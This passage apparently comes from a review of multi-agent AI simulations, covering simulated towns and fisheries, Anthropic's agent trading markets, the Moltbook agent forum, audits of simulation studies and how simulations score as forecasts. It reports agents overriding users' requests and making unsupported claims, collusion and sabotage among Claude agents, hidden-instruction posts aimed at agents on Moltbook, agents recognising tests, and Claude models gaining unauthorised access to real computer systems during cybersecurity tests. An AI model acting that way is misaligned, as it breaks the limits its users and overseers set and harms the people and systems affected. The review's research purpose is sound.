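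The collapse counts describe models from 2024 and earlier. The newer models that Rehm tested survived far more often, but the rules had changed too, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the models improved. Akkil and colleagues also warn that nobody can exactly repeat their experiment once the companies withdraw the model versions it used.

### Does the case against social simulation apply?

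*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) describes two mismatches between what researchers build and what they want to learn. Its argument could seem to rule out most of this evidence.

One problem with these experiments is that a language model can play a role convincingly without simulating the person faithfully. A model playing a voter, for example, may converse believably but make its choices in a way no voter does. Small changes to the persona's wording can then alter the result, and the researcher may mistake the change for a discovery about voters.

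Li and Tao explicitly limit their argument to agents that stand in for people, and this first objection is much weaker when the agents are used to study AI. Gemini may not choose at all like a person, but someone who plans to deploy Gemini needs to observe how it chooses.

Some of the problem remains, because the agents in Emergence World were playing roles. An agent that reads about its character's thirst for revenge may burn down a library because the character would do so in a story. The same model might never do anything comparable as a purchasing agent. The agent may also recognise that the town is a test. For both reasons, a Gemini agent in the town does not fully represent a deployed one.

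The other mismatch is that a society is more than agents talking to one another. Li and Tao argue that the environment is often the main cause of what happens. The same people can behave very differently under a different voting rule, pricing mechanism or method of choosing which posts they see. A researcher who leaves these rules out, or invents them carelessly, may attribute to the agents an effect that the environment caused.

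This objection applies fully to AI agents, because replacing imitation people with real AI agents makes only one part of the experiment authentic. The deaths in the Grok town, for example, may be due more to the price of recharging than to Grok's character.

As a remedy, Li and Tao want researchers to write each simulation down as a kind of game, explicitly stating the state of the world, what each agent sees, when each agent acts, and how each action changes the state. This would take about a page for the fishery. The town in Emergence World looks more realistic but is harder to learn from, because such a description would be very hard to write when live news keeps coming in and many of the incentives exist only as sentences in a prompt.

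They also complain that researchers in this field often present a few striking episodes as evidence and say little about how much runs vary. The same complaint could be made about presenting one representative run per town and including a vote for self-deletion among the highlights.

### Changing one thing at a time

Later experiments have been more modest. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) used four settings with simulated users and everyday tasks, such as sharing a computing budget or placing a group food order. In each, it compared a group whose members had their own agents with a group served by a single agent. The groups with separate agents did worse in all four.

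This design is much better for detecting collective failure because it isolates the effect of interaction. The same models handled the same requests in both arrangements, so weak models alone can't explain the difference. Some teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

The remedies depended on the setting. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results for the shared budget. For food orders, it helped to stop agents from ordering before they had read their messages. The problem behaviours also varied considerably by model and setting, so a ranking of models from one environment may not hold in another. For example, Claude's clean record in a setting where other agents committed arson doesn't show that it would be the best model for splitting a restaurant bill.

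Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage among Claude agents. It suggests that such failures are hard to foresee because a quirk that is harmless in one agent might compound across many into an outcome nobody wants.

### Real ping-pong balls

The environment in these experiments can be real. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy. The agents then negotiated without further human involvement, each with a budget of $100. In the market whose deals were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Employees brought in the items, including snowboards and ping-pong balls, and exchanged them. One employee found that his agent had bought him a snowboard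 identical to the one he already owned.

Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time, without telling participants which of the four was real. In two of the four, each person was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Because the assignment was random, the two groups did not differ systematically in their members or belongings, so differences in the deals most likely came from the models.

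For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller than Haiku did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are considerable given that the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

The people with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where four means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku at 4.06. The survey could easily have missed a mild preference, though. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher. If they had chosen at random, 17 or more would have ranked Opus higher about 17% of the time.

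Whether this is a collective failure depends on whose interests we count, as with the pricing agents. Each dollar that Haiku's owner lost on a price went to the person on the other side of the deal. But Haiku's disadvantage shows up only next to a stronger agent. In a test by itself, it would have traded competently and left its owner satisfied.

This evidence is much closer to deployment than the town is, because the goods and owners were real and, in at least one version, so were the consequences. But the participants were volunteers from one office, trading with colleagues and spending their employer's money, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The experiment therefore did not test agents that try to cheat strangers.

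A sequel shows how useful it can be to experiment with real AI agents. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the earlier experiment, the choice of model made more difference than the instructions.

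Researchers can restore a market of AI agents to its exact starting point, change one thing and run it again. This gives them a realistic starting point and enough runs to measure chance variation. Nobody can do this with a human market, because the traders would remember the first run and wouldn't stay for thirty.

In the sequel, the market fell short mostly because agents didn't know enough about their owners. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A simulation that gives each agent a complete list of its owner's preferences would leave this problem out and probably make the market look better than it is.

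### Moltbook, where people joined in

Unlike the closed town, Moltbook was not designed as an experiment. It is a Reddit-style forum that opened to AI agents in early 2026. Li and Tao mention reports that tens of thousands of agents there had spontaneously produced governance structures, token economies and a religion. If they had done so without human help, it would have been striking evidence of how agents behave on their own.

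Humans helped produce much of the activity on Moltbook. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) estimated how much of it was autonomous, mainly by checking whether accounts posted at regular intervals, as an unattended program would. The autonomous share was 9.2% at the peak before a security breach shut the site down, and 47.9% in the burst of activity after it reopened. The posts that led people to think the agents were conscious were concentrated in the parts of the data with the most human influence.

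These figures are inferred from timing, and a low autonomous share doesn't mean that people typed everything else, since an owner can suggest a topic and leave the agent to write the post. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public traces alone cannot show how much of the activity came from human prompting and how much from agent autonomy, including for "Crustafarianism", the supposed religion.

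*When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write configuration files that determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up, so even an agent that posts unattended follows somebody's plan. People also got around the checks meant to keep humans out, and ran large campaigns of spam and of posts with hidden instructions for any agent that read them. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that posted 6,384 times in fifteen days, or about once every three and a half minutes, day and night. A program surely ran that account, but the study did not verify that programs ran all the others.

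Studies of Moltbook found that its agents formed less of a society than the headlines had suggested. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) covers the site's first three and a half days. Like human social networks, the site had a few very active members and short paths between any two members, but many kinds of network have these features. The conversations were shallow, and agents rarely replied to those who had replied to them. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that autonomous agents returned one another's comments 23 times less often than people do on human networks.

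*Form Without Function* (2026) proposes a useful test for such cases. When designers give a site votes, follows and replies, researchers still have to check whether these features serve the same functions as they do among people. The same test would suit Emergence World, whose Claude town had a legislature. Because 98% of votes were in favour, it's hard to tell whether the agents were deliberating.

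The closed simulations leave out the agents' owners, who on Moltbook interfered, showed off, made money and attacked one another through their agents. The clearest harm there came from these owners. Moltbook doesn't prove the simulations wrong, but a forecast of how agents will behave on an open network would have to include owners, and a simulation of ten agents in a sealed town gives no information about how many owners there will be or what they will want.

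Some projects try to combine real-world conditions with experimental control. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes AI Village, where 27 agents work with real internet tools and leave notes in their own Google and GitHub accounts for later versions of themselves. Because the organisers run the agents, they can tell an agent's action from an outsider's, which nobody could do reliably on Moltbook. But the magazine likens the village to a field site rather than a controlled experiment. There is only one village, and when something goes wrong there, nobody can rerun the same week under the same conditions with a different model.

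## Audits and reproductions of simulated societies

When researchers publish a simulation's code and prompts, anyone can change one sentence of a prompt and see whether the result still holds. Several teams have done this, and others have checked hundreds of published simulations for common flaws. Most of those simulations use language models to represent people, so some of the criticism doesn't apply when the agents represent AI systems, but much of it does.

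### Six criteria

The largest audit is *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026). Its auditors searched four databases, found 350 papers reporting 576 studies, and rated each study on six criteria, whose initials spell PIMMUR.

| Criterion | What it requires | Typical failure | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role. | The agents differ only in name. | 85.4% |
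| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do. | The researcher invents the choices of ten "peers" who don't exist. | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep track of earlier rounds. | Every agent acts only once. | 83.5% |
| Minimal-Control | Instructions don't push agents towards the expected result. | The prompt tells agents to be biased in a study of bias. | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't work out what the experiment is about. | The agents play a famous textbook game. | 37.7% |
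| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on real people. | The only comparison is with another model. | 36.1% |

Of the studies, 91.1% failed at least one criterion and 2.4% met all six. The rest had no recorded failure but left out information that the auditors needed.

The 91.1% failure rate is less bad than it sounds, because a study fails if it misses any one of six criteria. If 70% of studies met each criterion, independently of the others, 88% would still fail at least one. The rates for the separate criteria are more informative, although some of the standards are lenient. For example, a study can meet the Profile criterion by giving its agents occupations and nothing else.

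### How the auditors measured steering and recognition

The auditors used six recent language models to judge two of the criteria. To measure recognition, they showed the models each study's instructions and asked what the simulation was for. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. To measure steering, they asked whether the instructions contained anything that could push agents towards the expected behaviour. The models judged that 50.6% of the instructions did.

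The steering figure depends on the judge. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged steering in 72% of cases and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 27%. On 33 simulations that humans also judged, the models' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models often flagged personality traits, which the human reviewers considered a normal way to make agents differ. Deleting the suspicious sentence and rerunning the simulation would be a better test, but the auditors could not do that for 576 studies.

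The 65.2% recognition figure measures how often models can name an experiment when asked, which is probably more often than recognition affects the result. A model that can name the experiment may not think about it while playing, and may not act differently if it does.

Recognition also varied widely by subject. The models identified the purpose in 91.2% of cases for studies of public goods and shared resources, which include simulated fisheries. The figure was 62.2% for markets and prices and 25% for open-ended societies of agents, though the audit included only ten of those. Agents in an elaborate simulated town may therefore be less likely than those in a fishery to identify the result the researcher hopes for, although the town is harder to learn from.

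The auditors believe the problem is getting worse as models improve, because older models recognised only 50.8% of experiments in a pilot review. But the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of papers, which may explain some of the increase in recognition.

### Fake news without the instruction to be biased

The auditors also reproduced five published simulations with the flaws repaired. One of these, by Liu and colleagues in 2024, studied how fake news spreads. Two agents started with a false story. In every round, agents talked to randomly chosen peers, reflected on what they had heard, and decided whether to believe it. The original prompt told the agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs, and the results then appeared to show human-like confirmation bias.

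When the auditors deleted that instruction, the average share of agents who believed the story fell from 56.1% to 32.8%. To check that the drop wasn't just a reaction to a change in wording, they paraphrased both versions of the prompt and found a difference of 16.1 percentage points. In their written reasoning, agents given the instruction repeated it word for word and endorsed the story, while those without it often wrote that the claim needed independent verification.

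The auditors overstate their result when they say that the effect "largely collapsed". Deleting the instruction reduced belief in the story by about two-fifths, but a third of the agents still believed it. The instruction caused much of the spread, and the audit doesn't show what caused the rest.

Steering can also hide a failure. In another reproduction, fifteen agents passed a message down a chain. The original prompt asked them to be as accurate as possible, and the message lost its meaning faster when the auditors removed that request. Anyone relying on the original version to judge whether deployed agents will garble each other's messages would have been falsely reassured.

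### Friends, enemies and a textbook theory

Another of the five simulations tested balance theory, an idea from social psychology about groups of three. The theory counts a group as balanced if all three members are friends, if two friends share an enemy, or, in a later version, if all three are enemies. A group is unbalanced if one member has two friends who are enemies of each other.

In Cisneros-Velarde's original 2024 simulation, agents saw a complete list of who liked whom and then decided how to change their own relationships. Every model the auditors tested recognised the theory from these instructions, and some agents cited it in their reasoning before choosing.

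The auditors removed the list and had the three agents talk in a group, so the agents had to infer who was friendly with whom. The share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. When the auditors tried some of the repairs separately, conversation alone made almost no difference, varied agent profiles lowered the share by 14 points, and hiding the purpose lowered it by 26.

This is good but inconclusive evidence that recognising the theory can change agents' behaviour. To hide the theory, the auditors recommend not asking directly whether an agent's opinion of another will be positive or negative. Removing that question may change behaviour for reasons unrelated to whether agents recognise the theory.

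Each of the three relationships can be friendly or hostile, which makes eight combinations, and five of them count as balanced. If both members of each pair always agree about their relationship, choosing each relationship by coin flip would make 62.5% of groups balanced, so the original 60.7% may never have been evidence of a drive towards balance. The chance figure is lower if the simulation allows one-sided friendships. The repaired version may be more interesting, because its 34.4% is well below 62.5%. Contrary to the theory's prediction, its agents tended to stay friends with two people who disliked each other.

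### A pattern that survived

In the third example, a 2023 simulation by De Marzo and colleagues, a social network grows by one agent at a time. Each new agent sees how many friends every existing agent has and then chooses its own friends. A few agents end up with far more friends than the rest. The number of friends per agent roughly follows a power law, which means that very popular agents are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

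When the auditors hid the friend counts and had agents get to know one another by talking, the pattern persisted. The exponent, which describes how quickly agents become rarer as popularity increases, was 1.90 in the original design and 2.13 in the new one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test wasn't very demanding, because the auditors used 300 agents instead of the original 2,500 to save money, and the exponent is hard to estimate precisely from a small network.

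Even so, the reproduction made the pattern more credible while weakening the original explanation for it. If agents become popular when no one can see how popular they already are, then the pattern doesn't depend on seeing those numbers.

Each of the five simulations had complete published code, was presented as resembling human behaviour, and had already failed on steering or recognition. Four of the five changed substantially when repaired, but the auditors did not choose them at random, so that proportion does not necessarily apply to the 576 studies.

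### The same persona as prose or as a list

Changing the instructions without changing their meaning can also change a result. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had two copies of a language model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each copy earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

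Both agents had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, as a bullet list and as a table, and changed nothing else. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was a bullet list than when it was a paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2, so a test of DeepSeek alone would have suggested that the format hardly mattered.

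A follow-up by the same team, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), gives the underlying rates for GPT-5.2, whose cooperation fell from 98.2% with the paragraph to 23.0% with the list. The drop lowered each agent's score by about 1.5 points a round, half the score from steady cooperation. For DeepSeek, the largest gap in cooperation between any two formats was 7.7 percentage points.

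The follow-up also tested single agents against four scripted opponents, including one that always cooperates and one that copies the agent's last move. Changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against these scripts, compared with 75.2 when two copies played each other. Interaction also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it for DeepSeek. One plausible reason for the increase is that when one agent cooperates slightly less, its partner responds by cooperating less too. A company that tested these agents only against scripts could therefore seriously underestimate how much a change of format matters when they interact.

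This may help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models cooperate. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, compare three well-known studies. In one, models kept cooperating even when their opponents defected up to 30% of the time. In another, models never cooperated again after a single defection. In the third, the fishery study by Piatti and colleagues, most models emptied the lake. The studies used different games, models and prompts, and the experiment with personas suggests that the differences between prompts could be large enough to explain such contradictions.

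Audits also need to be repeated. Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 agents arguing about AI regulation on a social network. In the first paper, GPT-5.2 agents interacted more with like-minded agents when they saw ten posts at a time instead of five, but how often agents became active had no significant effect. In the follow-up, how often GPT-5.2 agents were active had a significant effect, but the number of posts they saw did not. The two papers used different statistical methods, which may explain some of the difference, but it would be unwise to rely on either paper's findings about which settings matter.

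### Three grades of claim

Ye and colleagues distinguish three grades of claim and ask for more checks on a simulation as the claim gets stronger. The examples below apply their grades to the fishery.

| Grade | Example | Audit needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | "Agents like these can empty the lake." | Show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. |
| Mechanism | "They empty it because they ignore one another's catches." | Also vary the agents' descriptions, their memory, the rules of interaction, the environment and the way of measuring the outcome. |
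| Policy | "Telling agents the sustainable catch will protect a real resource." | Apply the highest standard, because readers may take the simulated effect for a reliable prediction. |

They also want stricter audits when a simulation is more open-ended or when more is at stake.

A strict possibility proof needs only one valid run. A claim about "agents like these" also needs the modest audit in the first row, and that claim is usually what makes the result worth reporting.

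Before running an audit, researchers should decide which changes ought to affect the result. In the fishery, the rate at which fish breed is part of the problem, so a collapse that occurs only at low rates is a finding of limited scope. If the collapse occurs only when personas are written as bullet lists, Ye and colleagues call it "implementation-sensitive", because the format of the persona isn't part of the problem. Their other verdicts are "robust" and "inconclusive". Finding no significant difference after a change isn't enough to call a result robust, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

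An obvious objection is the number of runs required. Ye and colleagues list thirteen kinds of choice that an audit could vary. With three options for each, there are about 1.6 million combinations, which would take 48 million runs at thirty runs each. Changing one choice at a time would take only 27 configurations and 810 runs, but would miss any effect that appears only when two choices change together. They recommend testing the choices most likely to affect the particular claim and reporting which ones were left untested. That is sensible, but it relies on researchers to guess correctly which choices could change the result, and few people would have guessed that using bullet points was one of them.

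### Believable, stable and still wrong

A simulation can be robust and still not resemble its target. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed how 35 papers had validated simulations with language-model agents. Twelve relied mainly on people or other language models judging whether the behaviour seemed human. Fourteen relied mainly on a loose resemblance to a well-known social pattern, and twelve on comparisons with human data. (Some papers used more than one main method.)

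The reviewers looked for evidence that a model's output was accurate enough for its intended purpose, and found that even the most rigorous papers fell short of showing this. Believability is a particularly weak test, because language models are very good at sounding believable. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* uses the term "fluency fallacy" for failing to notice a bad decision because the agent explains it well.

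The published version of the review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), points out that language models are trained on the scientific literature. This complicates comparisons with known patterns, because when simulated people behave as a famous study found people do, the model may just be repeating the study.

Comparisons with human data that check only averages can also miss differences in how much agents and people vary. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent simulations. Fourteen had been compared with some evidence about people, all of them on averages but only nine on variation. In most of those nine, the agents varied less than people do. In a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, for instance, GPT-4 chose the same popular numbers as human players but far fewer of the others. Wu and colleagues call this the "average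 persona", and recommend that researchers whose agents vary too little make only qualitative claims about the group.

*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* warns that a simulation settles on a stable but biased answer when its agents drift towards their model's default opinion. Repeated runs then give similar results, so tests for instability don't detect the bias, and more runs would make the researcher more confident in the biased answer.

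### When the agents represent AI

*The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly exempts studies of how machine collectives behave, as long as they don't claim to describe people. Exempting them from the full checklist is reasonable, because some of its fixes would make a simulation of AI agents worse, but these studies should still address the questions behind the checklist.

The Profile criterion is the clearest case where a repair could make a simulation less accurate. A company might deploy a hundred purchasing agents with the same model and instructions, although a hundred people with the same personality would be absurd. In the fixed-catch lake, differences between agents could make collapse several hundred times rarer, so a researcher who gives AI agents invented hobbies and temperaments to make them more varied could remove the failure she is looking for. The right amount of variety is whatever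 the deployed population has. Likewise, the "average persona" may accurately represent an AI workforce, even though it is a flaw in a simulated electorate.

Memory should also match the product, so if the deployed agent starts each task afresh, the simulated one should too. Interaction is more important, because a failure isn't collective unless it arises from how agents affect one another. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* proposes a useful test, in which the researcher replaces the language-model agents with simple programs that make each choice as often as the originals did, regardless of what the others do. If the group outcome stays the same, interaction probably didn't cause it. Nobody has reported running this test on the GPT-5-mini town in Emergence World, where the agents died because they didn't do what they needed to survive. If the simple programs died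 out too, it would be misleading to call the deaths a society's failure.

Steering matters just as much for AI agents as for simulated people, but the test is slightly different. An instruction belongs in the simulation if deployed agents would be steered the same way. Telling pricing agents to maximise long-run profit steers them, but a real firm might well write that instruction, so it belongs. An instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" belongs only if someone plans to deploy agents with it.

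By this standard, the effect of bullet points is an artefact when the simulation is meant to represent people, but not when it is meant to represent AI agents. People's personalities aren't written as lists, so a simulation of people shouldn't depend on the format. AI agents do receive their instructions in some format. The experiment therefore shows that an employee who reformats a paragraph as a list could make a cooperative pair of agents uncooperative, which is a possibility proof that companies should care about.

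Recognition also still matters, but there are two kinds. An agent may recognise the problem, for instance that it shares a resource that others could exhaust. This is realistic, because deployed agents are trained on the same textbooks and may recognise it too. An agent may also recognise the test and conclude that no real fish, money or customers are at stake, which would usually be false in deployment. The audit's question about a simulation's purpose doesn't distinguish between the two.

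Recognition is also hard to correct for because it could bias the result in either direction. An agent that spots a test of cooperation may show unusual restraint to do well, while one that is playing a role, as in Emergence World, may behave worse than it would when doing real work.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and take a real setting for a simulation. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests, Claude models were told they were in a simulation, but an error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes the company as blaming poor operational security, but also "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Reckless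 behaviour in a simulation is therefore a concern even if the agent believed that nothing was real, because it might believe the same thing after deployment.

Realism also still matters, but the relevant data come from deployed AI agents. For a simulated fishery of purchasing agents, that would mean logs of what such agents order when supplies run low, not human fishing records.

### What a failed audit leaves standing

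A failed audit usually narrows the conditions under which a possibility proof holds, without refuting it. In Axtell's terms, a run proves "R if A", where R is the result and A is the assumptions, including every line of the prompt. The original fake-news simulation still proves that its agents spread the story under its instructions. But the reproduction shows that getting the original amount of belief requires a prompt that tells the agents to be biased, whereas a reader might have assumed that the agents only had to talk to one another.

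How much this matters depends on how common the extra condition is. Few companies would tell an agent to distrust whatever contradicts it, so a failure that requires that instruction has little practical importance. A failure that requires bullet points in the prompt would still be worth worrying about, because many companies use them. The worst case is a failure that requires a software bug, because it shows nothing about agents. Larooij and Törnberg note that some findings from older agent-based models turned out to come from such errors.

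The damage to a forecast is usually much greater. Suppose someone wants to predict how often pairs of GPT-5.2 agents will cooperate after deployment. In the experiment, the cooperation rate was 98.2% with one format and 23.0% with another. Averaging them gives 60.6%, a rate that neither kind of pair showed. A better forecast would require knowing how many deployed agents have each format and what happens when an agent with a paragraph meets one with a list. The experiment didn't test such mixed pairs, because both players always had the same format. The forecaster would also need the same information about every other choice that affects cooperation, including those that nobody has thought to vary.

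A simulation that fails an audit because its results change with the prompt can still be used for forecasting if the forecaster knows the exact configuration that will be deployed. A company that plans to deploy two agents with a particular model, prompt and set of tools can run that configuration many times and use the results as a starting point for a forecast. It would have to repeat the runs whenever someone edited the prompt or the provider updated the model.

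## How simulations have done as forecasts

A company that has simulated its exact configuration of agents hundreds of times knows how often those agents fail in the simulation. To turn that rate into a forecast, it has to define what counts as a failure, set a time horizon, state a probability for the real system, and choose a rule for scoring that probability against the outcome.

A forecast can be scored only if it specifies an event, a period and a probability. For agents that share a pool of computing time, "the agents may cause problems" is too vague to score. "The pool will fall below 5% of capacity for at least an hour in March" specifies the event and the period, and lacks only a probability. The Emergence World team suggested that a town's first week reveals its future, but gave no probabilities, so that suggestion can't be scored either.

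### Scoring a probability

The most common scoring rule, the Brier score, averages the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

B = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for month i, and oᵢ is 1 if the failure happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Month | Forecast | Did the pool run low? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
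| January | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| February | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| March | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| April | 40% | No | 0.16 |

The average is 0.075. Forecasting 50% every month would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 25% every month, the rate at which the pool did run low, would have scored about 0.19. This forecaster did better than both, but four months are far too few to rule out luck.

The rule rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest (best) when p equals q, so she gains nothing by exaggerating a danger or playing it down.

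Forecasts of rare failures are much harder to score. If the pool runs low in 1% of months, a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.0100 on average, and one who correctly says 1% scores 0.0099. It would take a very long record to tell them apart, although only the second warns of the risk. A logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, gives the 0% forecast an infinite penalty, but only once the pool runs low.

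### From failing runs to a probability

In the fixed-catch lake, the probability of collapse was 10%, 50% or 90% depending on the range of catches. The general formula is an average over settings:

P(failure) = Σ w(s) × p(s)

A setting s is everything the researcher has to choose, such as the model, the prompts, the number of agents and the supply. The failure rate p(s) is the share of runs that fail in that setting, and the weight w(s) is how likely the setting is in the target.

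Suppose a team simulates the computing pool 100 times in each of three settings.

| Setting | Runs that fail | Likelihood in the real pool |
|---|---|---|
| Ample supply | 1% | 90% |
| Tight supply, varied agents | 20% | 8% |
| Tight supply, identical agents | 80% | 2% |

Of the 300 runs, 101 fail, or about 34%. Weighting each setting's failure rate by its likelihood gives 0.9% + 1.6% + 1.6%, or about 4%. The team had good reason to run the dangerous settings as often as the safe one, because it learned more from them, but the 34% mostly reflects how it divided its runs. If the likelihoods were 60%, 25% and 15% instead, the same simulation would imply a failure probability of about 18%.

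The simulation can also be wrong about each setting. If e(s) is the gap between the real failure rate and the simulated one, the formula becomes:

P(failure) = Σ w(s) × [p(s) + e(s)]

If the team left out a human operator who would prevent half of the failures, the 4% should be about 2%. If it left out delays that add three percentage points in every setting, the 4% should be about 7%. Running the simulation more times gives a more precise p(s) but doesn't help estimate w(s) or e(s). The best way to estimate e(s) is to compare the method's earlier simulations with what later happened.

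### Runs without a failure

When no run fails, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If we set this chance to 5%, we get p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound is about 0.1%.

The approximation is poor for small numbers of runs, where the exact formula is better. Piatti's and Rehm's teams ran each model and condition five times. If all five runs are clean, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45%.

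This bound applies only to the simulated world, and only to the settings the researcher sampled. Suppose she has 3,000 clean runs, but 5% of real deployments use a setting she never tried. All of those deployments could fail, so her runs can't rule out a real failure rate of 5%, which is fifty times the bound.

### Austria, quarter by quarter

Economies are good for testing simulations as forecasts because statistical offices publish new figures every quarter. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) simulated Austria's economy at full scale, with more than eight million people and firms in 62 industries. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a review, describes this as the most influential model of its kind so far.

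The team matched the model to the state of the economy in each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019. Each time, they ran it forward by up to three years and averaged 500 runs. They then compared its errors with those of standard forecasting models. One of these, an AR(1), predicts each figure from only its own last value. Another, a vector autoregression (VAR), predicts eight figures together, each from the last values of all eight.

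| Quarters ahead | Error in GDP compared with the VAR | Error in GDP compared with the AR(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% larger | 2% smaller |
| 4 | 26% smaller | 6% larger |
| 12 | 49% smaller | 3% larger |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The team acknowledges that VARs with many parameters typically forecast poorly and that AR models are hard to beat, so the left-hand column is less impressive than it looks. The simulation, with its millions of agents, forecast GDP about as well as an AR model, which is a one-line formula. The team also tested a version of the standard model that central banks use, and it did no better on GDP and much worse on interest rates.

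The team describes its model as the first agent-based one that can "compete with" the standard models, and that is fair. Unlike the formula, the model can also break its forecasts down by industry and simulate a policy that nobody has tried.

The team made these predictions after the fact with revised data, so they were not forecasts in the strict sense. Austria's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, appear four to five years late, so nobody in 2012 could have run the model with the tables it used for that year. Poledna and colleagues say they mainly wanted to know how well the model fits the Austrian economy, and they leave a test with the data available at the time to later research.

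In another test, the models received the actual future values of exports, imports and government spending. The AR model's error in forecasting GDP three years ahead fell from 2.89 to 1.44, and the agent-based model's fell from about 2.97 to about 1.26. Knowing the future conditions reduced the error far more than choosing the better model did. In the formula for P(failure), knowing those conditions corresponds to knowing which setting will occur.

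Newer tests give conflicting results on how much the agents' rules matter. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extended the Austrian model to 38 countries. It reports smaller errors than the original and attributes the improvement to more realistic rules, more detailed data and systematic calibration. But in its example for Austria from 2015 to 2018, every model's investment forecasts were poor.

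*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) also forecast Austrian GDP, but with very different rules for how firms form, compete and close. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those of Poledna and colleagues. The paper concludes that the accuracy comes mainly from the input-output table and hardly at all from the agents' behavior.

The AR(1) model weakens that conclusion because it forecasts GDP about as well without an input-output table. Equal accuracy therefore can't show that the table is responsible. It does suggest that a good forecast is poor evidence for the agents' rules, since models with very different rules, or no agents at all, can forecast equally well.

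### Looking for a prediction made in advance

Researchers who build social simulations have argued for years about whether any of their models has predicted something nobody yet knew. In 2018, organisers had to cancel a competition to predict the Swedish general election. In 2019, Bruce Edmonds, Gary Polhill and David Hales issued a public challenge, *Predicting Social Systems*, asking for documented examples of simulations that had predicted some aspect of a complex social system.

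Edmonds later reported that only one person had sent him a candidate, and that it explained data that were already known. His own search of the literature had found no convincing case either. Such predictions may still be possible, since few people had tried to make them. But a company that wants to rely on a simulated failure rate has very little past evidence that such forecasts work.

The covid pandemic prompted many attempts. In the same discussion, Edmonds remarked that many of the teams denied they were forecasting, and that none yet had a good track record. They kept adjusting their models to the latest data, which he thought was closer to explanation than prediction. His remark was made early in a fast-moving field and was not a systematic assessment, so it is weak evidence about how the models did later.

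Researchers used some epidemic simulations to ask what would have happened under different policies. The *Inverse Generative Social Science Workshop* describes an agent-based model of Piedmont, in Italy, that simulated the authorities acting at a different time or protecting only fragile people. The model's outcomes varied widely from run to run, so any single run is a poor forecast. The answers are also very hard to check, because nobody can observe the epidemic that Piedmont would have had under other rules.

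One large test did require predictions of unseen events. A team had to use 30 months of records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to predict the next month's activity. The simulation covered about 3 million users performing 30 million actions on 6 million projects. The team tried several kinds of agent, some quite elaborate. The most successful method overall simply had each agent draw its actions at random from a fixed distribution.

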